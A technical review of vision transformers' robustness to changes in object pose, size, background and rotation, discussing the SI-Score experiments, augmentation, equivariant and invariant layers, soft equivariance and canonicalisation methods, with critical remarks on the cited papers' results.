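Zooming a photograph changes the object and its background together. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, used computer graphics to change them separately. They placed 3D models from 54 classes, with 50 objects in each, in front of photographic backgrounds. They varied the object's size, position and pose (its orientation in three dimensions), the colour of the lighting, and the background. This produced more than 7 million images, including 1.1 million with one property changed, 3.1 million with two, and 2.7 million with all five.

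The researchers chose a standard value for each property, such as upright for pose, to imitate how most photographs show objects. They fine-tuned 11 pretrained models on objects with every property at its standard value, then tested them on new objects, first with the same values and then with one property varied. The table gives the drop in accuracy between the two tests, in percentage points.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Size | Pose | Background | Position | Lighting colour |
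|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet | 84.4% | 17.0 | 46.6 | 14.4 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| ViT, ImageNet-21k | 84.4% | 18.0 | 47.0 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.0% | 20.6 | 50.6 | 18.4 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-21k | 86.7% | 19.5 | 46.7 | 29.9 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Average of all 11 models | 82.7% | 20.2 | 50.0 | 22.1 | 6.4 | 3.2 |

The paper finds that pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k improves robustness overall. But for these two ViTs, it made no real difference to the accuracy drops from changes in size and pose.

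For size, ViTs lost 17 to 18 points when the whole model was fine-tuned, compared with 25 to 27 when only a linear classifier was trained on its features. The paper nevertheless concludes that fine-tuning makes models less robust. Over all properties and models, the average drop was slightly larger with fine-tuning, at 20.4 points rather than 19.8, but only because of the masked autoencoder MAE. With a linear classifier, MAE scored just 21% in the standard setting, so it had little accuracy to lose. When MAE is excluded, fine-tuning reduces the average drop from 21.0 points to 19.4.

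Nearly all the reported accuracies in the standard setting are multiples of 1/54, which suggests that this test had only 54 images, one per class. If so, a score of 84% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and so is every drop calculated from it. The images also limit the experiment because they are unlike photographs. Without fine-tuning, CLIP recognised only 30.1% of the objects in the standard setting, and 18.4% when their size varied.

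### How much variation does training need?

Ibrahim and colleagues then added varied images to the training set in two ways. In one, they varied a fraction of every training object's images, and accuracy improved steadily as that fraction grew. For size and pose, a fairly large gap remained even when half the images varied.

In a harder version, only some of the training objects varied and the rest always appeared in the standard setting. The next table gives the results for the fine-tuned ViTs, with the model pretrained on ImageNet first in each cell and the one pretrained on ImageNet-21k second.

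| Training objects that vary | Accuracy at varied sizes | Share of size gap closed | Accuracy in varied poses | Share of pose gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5%, 66.4% | – | 37.8%, 37.5% | – |
| 5% | 44.2%, 42.6% | −137%, −132% | 40.1%, 39.8% | 5%, 5% |
| 25% | 65.9%, 67.7% | −9%, 7% | 62.7%, 61.4% | 53%, 51% |
| 50% | 71.7%, 70.6% | 25%, 23% | 68.5%, 68.4% | 66%, 66% |
| 75% | 77.5%, 75.0% | 59%, 47% | 71.3%, 71.5% | 72%, 72% |
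| 95% | 78.5%, 76.1% | 65%, 54% | 73.4%, 73.8% | 76%, 77% |

Varying the size of only 5% of the training objects lowered accuracy at varied sizes by more than 20 points compared with varying none, which the paper attributes to overfitting. Presumably the models learned what those few objects look like at different sizes instead of learning to handle size in general. Accuracy clearly improved only when somewhere between a quarter and half of the objects varied in size. Varying pose caused no such drop, perhaps because accuracy in unfamiliar poses was already so low.

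At 95%, the gap between standard and varied sizes is only 1.2 points for the ViT pretrained on ImageNet, compared with 17.0 originally. As with rotation augmentation, the smaller gap overstates the improvement, because accuracy at the standard size fell by 4.8 points while accuracy at varied sizes rose by 11.0. The test has only about 54 images, so the drop amounts to two or three more errors and may be partly noise.

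When half of the objects varied in one property, the gaps for the other properties shrank by 1 to 3 points on average. The pose gap shrank less than the others when a single other property varied, but more than the others when all five varied together.

### Does robustness carry over to other classes?

Robustness learned on some classes transferred poorly to the rest. During training, Ibrahim and colleagues varied one property in 27 of the 54 classes and kept the other 27 in the standard setting. On the classes trained only in the standard setting, the fine-tuned ViTs had size gaps of 49 and 46 points and pose gaps of 66 and 62. These gaps are much larger than those of models trained without any variation.

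A likely explanation is that the network learned to use unusual sizes as a clue to an object's class. If only cars and chairs appear at very small sizes in training, a network can lower its training loss by classifying every very small object as a car or a chair. The paper does not test this explanation.

The team also measured how similar the classes were by comparing their names in a language model's vocabulary. Only classes very similar to one that had varied in training did noticeably better, and the most dissimilar classes did worst. Among the classes in between, similarity made little difference.

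Ordinary augmentation largely avoids this problem because it applies the same transformations to every class. The risk is greater when the variation comes from how the photographs were collected. If a dataset contains aeroplanes at every distance but teapots only in close-up, a model trained on it may recognise distant aeroplanes well but misclassify distant teapots.

### What edits to a flat picture cannot do

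The models performed well when the object's position or the lighting colour changed, and poorly when the pose, size or background changed. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that this is because augmentation can imitate some changes better than others. Shifting a picture closely approximates moving the object, and changing its colours approximates different lighting, but pose and size are harder to imitate by editing pixels.

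A new pose reveals surfaces that the original photograph doesn't show, such as the underside of an overturned chair.

Size poses a different difficulty, because zooming or cropping a whole picture can't make one object smaller relative to the rest of the scene. If a dog is 100 pixels wide and the door next to it is 200 pixels wide, zooming by a factor k makes them 100k and 200k pixels wide, so the dog is still half as wide as the door.

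To change the ratio, an editor has to cut the dog out, resize it and paste it back. Shrinking it uncovers background that the photo didn't capture, so software has to generate those pixels. Pasting the dog onto a different background, as was done for the SI-Score images, avoids this problem but requires an accurate outline of every object. InAugment needs no outlines because it pastes rectangular pieces at new sizes over an unchanged background. However, the pieces often contain only part of the object, and sometimes none of it.

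## What reduces the gap besides augmentation?

Changing a ViT's layers, weights or input can also make it more robust. Building quarter-turn symmetry into the layers removes the entire loss at 90° with almost no drop in upright accuracy, but about 40% of the loss at 45° remains. A milder constraint on the weights of a pretrained ViT closed 75% of the gap for tilts within ±30°, although extra fine-tuning may explain much of that gain. Turning each image upright before classifying it helps with steep tilts, but it lowered a ViT-B/16's accuracy on upright images by about 5 points. These methods do little or nothing for rescaled images.

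### Building quarter turns into the layers

Nordström and colleagues divide the numbers in each token into five types, each of which changes in a fixed way when the image is rotated a quarter turn or mirrored.

| Type | Share of the token | After a quarter turn | After a left-right reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1/8 | same | same |
| A2 | 1/8 | same | changes sign |
| B1 | 1/8 | changes sign | same |
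| B2 | 1/8 | changes sign | changes sign |
| E, in pairs | 1/2 | (a, b) becomes (−b, a) | (a, b) becomes (−a, b) |

The average brightness of a patch is an example of type A1. An example of type E is the pair (a, b), where a is the sum of the pixel values in the left half of a patch minus the sum in the right half, and b is the sum in the bottom half minus the sum in the top half. A 16 by 16 patch with a white left half and a black right half gives (128, 0). An anti-clockwise quarter turn moves the white half to the bottom and changes the pair to (0, 128), so the pair acts like an arrow that turns with the picture.

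Every later operation has to preserve these rules. A linear layer may combine numbers only within one type, because the sum of a number that changes sign and one that doesn't would follow neither rule. This restriction leaves an eighth of the usual weights and 3/16 of the usual multiplications. Attention needs no change, since the dot product of a query and a key stays the same when both turn together. The activation function in the MLP would break the sign rules, so the layer converts the numbers into a form that a turn only reorders, applies the function and converts them back. Positional encodings must also match between places that a turn or reflection swaps.

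Halfway through the network, the invariant model discards signs and directions by replacing the A2, B1 and B2 numbers with their absolute values and each pair (a, b) with its length √(a² + b²). It keeps the A1 numbers. The remaining layers are ordinary and don't depend on the order of the tokens, so the class token is the same for all four orientations.

This model closes practically the whole gap, losing 0.0 points under quarter turns. On upright ImageNet images, the ViT-H version scores 84.7%, compared with 84.6% for an ordinary ViT-H, and the ViT-L version scores 84.0%, compared with 84.2% for an ordinary ViT-L. It needs roughly 40% less arithmetic but runs only about 15% faster, because GPUs handle its smaller matrices less efficiently. Keeping the symmetry in every layer works less well. A fully equivariant ViT-L, which has far fewer parameters, reached only 79.5%.

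### Why 45° is still a problem

The built-in symmetry covers only rotations by multiples of 90°, but the invariant models also lost less accuracy at 45°. The invariant ViT-H lost 5.4 points, compared with 13.1 for the ordinary ViT-H, and the invariant ViT-L lost 5.7, compared with 13.3. If the invariant and ordinary models score about equally on upright images, as they did in the other tests, the symmetry closes nearly 60% of the gap at 45°.

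A model invariant to 90° rotations gives the same answer at 60° as at −30°, so its accuracy repeats every 90°. An image can therefore be at most 45° from an orientation that the model treats as upright. An ordinary ViT keeps getting worse up to about 90°. If the invariant model's accuracy loss grows linearly up to 45°, it averages under 3 points over the full circle.

Some of the remaining loss has nothing to do with orientation, since the missing corners and the interpolation affect an invariant model too.

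It is less obvious why quarter-turn symmetry helps at 45°. One plausible reason is that training the invariant model on an upright image also trains it on the other three quarter-turns of that image. A 45° tilt is then halfway between two orientations the model has learned, whereas an ordinary ViT has learned only the upright one.

The symmetry can also be extended to smaller rotations, such as steps of 45°. Nordström and colleagues calculate that a linear layer would then need about one-ninth as many multiplications as an ordinary one, but they don't train such a model. A square grid of patches does not map onto itself when rotated by 45°, so the symmetry could only be approximate.

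### Why the hybrid is no more robust

The same team's hybrid model uses equivariant layers only in its first half and keeps the signs and directions when it passes the tokens to the ordinary layers in its second half. Those later layers can therefore use orientation, which makes the hybrid slightly more accurate on upright images than the invariant model.

It also loses about 13.5 points under both quarter turns and 45° rotations, slightly more than an ordinary ViT. The symmetry can protect a ViT's predictions only if an invariant step comes before its ordinary layers.

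### Ring-shaped filters for tissue images

*Equi-ViT* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) changes only the patch embedding, replacing its filter with two successive filters made of concentric rings. A ring looks the same however it is rotated, so these filters respond almost equally to a patch and its rotated copy.

The design was tested on a public set of 100,000 images of bowel tissue in nine classes. None of the models were trained on rotated images. The rotated scores are averages over rotations in 10° steps, and the last column shows how much accuracy varied across angles.

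| Model | Upright | Rotated | Standard deviation over angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT | 88.2% | 83.1% | 6.9 |
| ViT with two ordinary filters | 84.8% | 77.6% | 7.3 |
| ViT with filters equivariant to fixed turns | 85.5% | 74.5% | 5.1 |
| Equi-ViT | 87.0% | 86.8% | 0.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.7% | 87.3% | 5.1 |
| ResNet-18 with ring filters | 95.6% | 95.2% | 0.2 |

Equi-ViT closes 73% of the ordinary ViT's gap but loses 1.2 points on upright images. The ViT in the third row did worse than the ordinary one despite its equivariant filters. Chen and colleagues attribute this to angles that fall between the filters' fixed rotations. The hybrid's results suggest a further reason, because both models pass orientation information on to ordinary layers, whereas ring filters discard it at the start.

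A ring filter responds the same way to horizontal and vertical edges. That is reasonable for tissue images, but it could reduce accuracy on everyday photographs. Filter size also matters. Accuracy on rotated images fell to 74.3% with a single ring filter as large as the patch.

The ResNet-18 with ring filters, a convolutional network, scored more than 8 points higher than Equi-ViT on both tests, with 3.9 million parameters to Equi-ViT's 86 million. The experiment did not include the most relevant comparison, an ordinary ViT trained on rotated tissue.

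### Soft equivariance

Rahman and colleagues start from a pretrained model and restrict its weights so that its responses change less under rotation, without requiring full symmetry. A filter w responds to a patch x with the value w·x. If the image turns by a small angle t, the patch becomes roughly x + tAx, where A is a matrix and Ax gives the rate at which each pixel value changes with the angle. The response therefore changes by roughly t(w·Ax).

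A singular value decomposition of A splits all possible filters into basic patterns, each with a number σ that limits how fast its response can change. The method removes every pattern with σ above a cut-off b. For the filter that remains,

|w·Ax| ≤ b‖w‖‖x‖.

On an ideal disc, σ is the number of times a pattern repeats around the centre. Rings have σ = 0, and a half-white, half-black disc has mostly σ = 1 content. A cut-off just above zero would keep only rings, as in Equi-ViT, and a higher one would also keep coarse directional patterns. For layers whose output should rotate with the image, the same procedure limits the difference between rotating the layer's input and rotating its output.

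The guarantee applies to only one linear layer at a time, and an error term for treating a large rotation as a small one weakens it further.

The next table gives the ImageNet results for ViT-B/16. Its last two columns are for a canonicaliser, a small network that turns each picture upright before the ViT classifies it.

| Random angles within | Ordinary | Soft | Share closed | Canonicaliser | Share closed |
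|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright only | 81.7% | 82.3% | – | 76.5% | – |
| ±15° | 79.0% | 81.2% | 83% | 75.9% | −119% |
| ±30° | 77.3% | 80.6% | 75% | 75.8% | −34% |
| ±45° | 74.8% | 79.4% | 66% | 76.0% | 17% |
| ±60° | 72.7% | 77.6% | 54% | 75.9% | 36% |

At ±30°, accuracy rises from 77.29% to 80.56%. This 3.27-point gain recovers about 75% of the original 4.38-point drop. Upright accuracy also rises, from 81.67% to 82.28%. At ±30°, DINOv2-Base recovers 112% of its drop, while ResNet-50 recovers only 14%.

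The paper leaves unclear whether the ordinary models were also fine-tuned, so it is hard to tell how much of this comes from the constraint. If only the soft models were fine-tuned with RandAugment, some of the gains attributed to soft equivariance are due to augmentation. The rise in upright accuracy is a reason to suspect this, since the constraint only limits the functions the model can learn. But the rise could also be a real benefit of the constraint, because a more limited model can overfit less.

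The experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are easier to interpret because every model had the same 30 epochs of fine-tuning on randomly rotated images. The soft constraint barely changed the ViT's accuracy within ±30°, which went from 96.62% to 96.69% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.09% to 84.13% on CIFAR-100. In five repeated runs, combined accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 85.63% without the constraint and 85.67% with it, well within the variation between runs. DINOv2 gained 1.3 points on rotated CIFAR-100 images. Soft equivariance seems to add little to a ViT that already trains on rotated images, and the 75% on ImageNet probably reflects both the constraint and any fine-tuning that came with it.

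Constraining a pretrained ViT to full equivariance lowered its combined accuracy from 97.2% to 84.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.2% to 67.0% on CIFAR-100. An ordinary ViT's weights evidently rely on the patterns that the projection removes, so Rahman and colleagues keep more than 70% of them when adapting a pretrained model. It is better to train a fully equivariant ViT from scratch.

### Turning the picture upright first

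The canonicaliser in the table is a three-layer convolutional network equivariant to 20° rotations. When the input rotates by another 20°, the network's angle estimate shifts by 20° too, so the ViT should receive nearly the same image each time. This is why accuracy stays close to 76% in every row.

The canonicaliser's weakness is that it lowers accuracy on upright pictures by 5.2 points. A correct angle estimate would leave an upright picture unchanged, so most of the loss presumably comes from wrong estimates, which tilt the picture. DINOv2 lost only 1.1 points with the same kind of canonicaliser, perhaps because it is more robust to these tilts.

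Canonicalisation is most useful for steep tilts. Between 45° and 60°, accuracy is about 66% for the ordinary ViT-B/16, 72% for the soft version and 76% with the canonicaliser. The corresponding figures for DINOv2 are 76%, 79% and 82%. The method is therefore much better suited to cameras that can point in any direction than to ordinary photo collections. Tuggener and colleagues propose a similar approach, artificial mental rotation, which works with both convolutional networks and ViTs.

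*Tilt your Head* uses inverse transformation search, which needs neither an angle estimator nor a retrained classifier. The search tries a set of transformations on the image, keeps the versions that seem most similar to the classifier's training images, and continues from those. It improved ViT-B/16's accuracy on SI-Score's rotated objects and also helped two convolutional networks, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt.

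The method needs dozens of passes through the network for each image instead of one, because each level of the search has 17 candidates and the method also takes 50 samples with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The search also works only if the correct orientation looks the most familiar to the network, which fails for an upside-down 6 because it looks like a 9.

### How the alternatives compare with augmentation

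| Remedy | Model and data | Test | Upright change (points) | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated training images | Fine-tuned ViT-Base, three small datasets | All angles | −0.4 to −5.3 | 70–87% |
| Rotated training images | ViT-B/16 from scratch, ImageNet | All angles | About −17 (estimate) | 19% |
| Invariant layers | ViT-L and ViT-H, ImageNet | Quarter turns | −0.2 and +0.1 | 99% and 101% |
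| Ring filters | ViT-Base, tissue images | All angles | −1.2 | 73% |
| Soft equivariance | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ±30° | +0.6 | 75% |
| Canonicaliser | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ±30° | −5.2 | −34% |

The rows come from different tests, so a difference of 10 or 20 percentage points between them means little. The exception is the result for invariant layers, which follows from the architecture and would hold on any dataset. ViTs trained with augmentation, by contrast, still fell 1 to 2 points short even on quarter turns.

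For someone who already has a pretrained ViT, fine-tuning on rotated images is still the simplest choice. Invariant layers reduce the compute needed to run the model but require training from scratch, and a canonicaliser adds a second network that can introduce errors.

Augmentation could also complement invariant layers. Every angle lies within 45° of a multiple of 90°, so a ViT that is invariant to 90° rotations would need to train only on tilts of up to 45° in either direction to cover the full circle.

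### Does built-in symmetry still help at large scale?

Sceptics argue that a large enough model learns from data whatever symmetry it needs. The ordinary ViT that learned to read rotated digits and DINOv2's small accuracy losses on tilted photographs support this view. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 model of molecular structure, dropped its predecessor's built-in rotational symmetry and trained on randomly rotated molecules instead. Nordström and colleagues cite AlphaFold 3 in this debate and accept that equivariant networks have often been slower than ordinary ones.

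Rahman and colleagues argue that strict equivariance can also lower accuracy, because real data are only approximately symmetric. According to *Learning to Transform for Generalizable Instance wise Invariance* (Singhal, 2023), rotation invariance can help a model recognise flowers but make it worse at recognising animals, and the right set of invariances is often unknown in advance.

Nordström and colleagues present their results as clear evidence that equivariance can matter at scale. Their invariant ViT-H matches the ordinary one with about 60% of the arithmetic, and the savings grow with model size. In a speed test with equivariant layers throughout, a ViT-L ran 1.3 times as fast as its ordinary counterpart, and a ViT with 22 billion parameters, which they did not train, ran 3.5 times as fast. To check whether the benefit comes merely from having fewer weights, they replaced the equivariant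 patch embedding of a hybrid ViT-B with an unconstrained one and kept the layers that have fewer weights. Accuracy fell from 83.0% to 82.4%.

*Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain on upright ImageNet pictures. Its equivariant ViT-B scored 80.28% with 38 million parameters, against 77.18% for an ordinary ViT-B with 87 million. But the ordinary ViT-B was probably overfitting, since it did worse than the smaller ordinary ViT-S in the same paper (78.23%). The well-tuned DeiT-B reaches 81.8%. The gains were 0.3 points for the tiny model and 0.5 points for the small one.

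*REViT-v2* (Zaheer, Moon and Park, 2026) compares built-in symmetry with augmentation. Its equivariant model with 18 million parameters scored 79.3% on upright ImageNet images, against 72.1% for a ViT-S trained on rotations and flips. The equivariant model also uses convolutions and attention within small windows, and either could account for part of the difference. DeiT-S, which uses neither and was not trained on full rotations, scored slightly higher than the equivariant model.

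The disagreement is partly about what counts as large. All these equivariant ViTs trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, including those that used the DINOv2 recipe, so they show that the symmetry survives in big models but not that it still pays off with big datasets. Fu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between training and test error, whose main term is proportional to

1/√(nt),

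where n is the number of training images and t the number of built-in symmetries. Eight symmetries lower this term as much as eight times the data would. But the absolute saving shrinks as n grows, and with DINOv2's 142 million images it would be about a tenth of what it is on ImageNet. This is a limit and not a forecast, but it fits the sceptics' view that data can replace symmetry where accuracy on ordinary pictures is the goal. More data does not provide the guarantee that a quarter turn will leave the prediction unchanged, and it does not make the model cheaper to run.

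### Do any of these methods help with changes of size?

The equivariant ViTs cover only rotations and reflections, not rescaling. Each quarter turn maps the patch grid onto itself, and four of them restore the original image, whereas repeated enlargement never restores it and pushes part of it off the canvas. The guarantee that Rahman and colleagues prove for invariant layers doesn't cover all rescalings either, because it requires a compact set of transformations, such as the rotations of a circle, and the set of all possible scale factors is unbounded. Their image experiments test only rotations and reflections.

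Inverse transformation search can include changes of size, but it gained only 0.2 points on SI-Score's resized objects. Among methods that need no retraining, Bruce's correction to the attention scores has the clearest measured gain. It typically closed about a third of the gap on photographs when the resolution changed, but it does not help with a small object in a picture of ordinary size.
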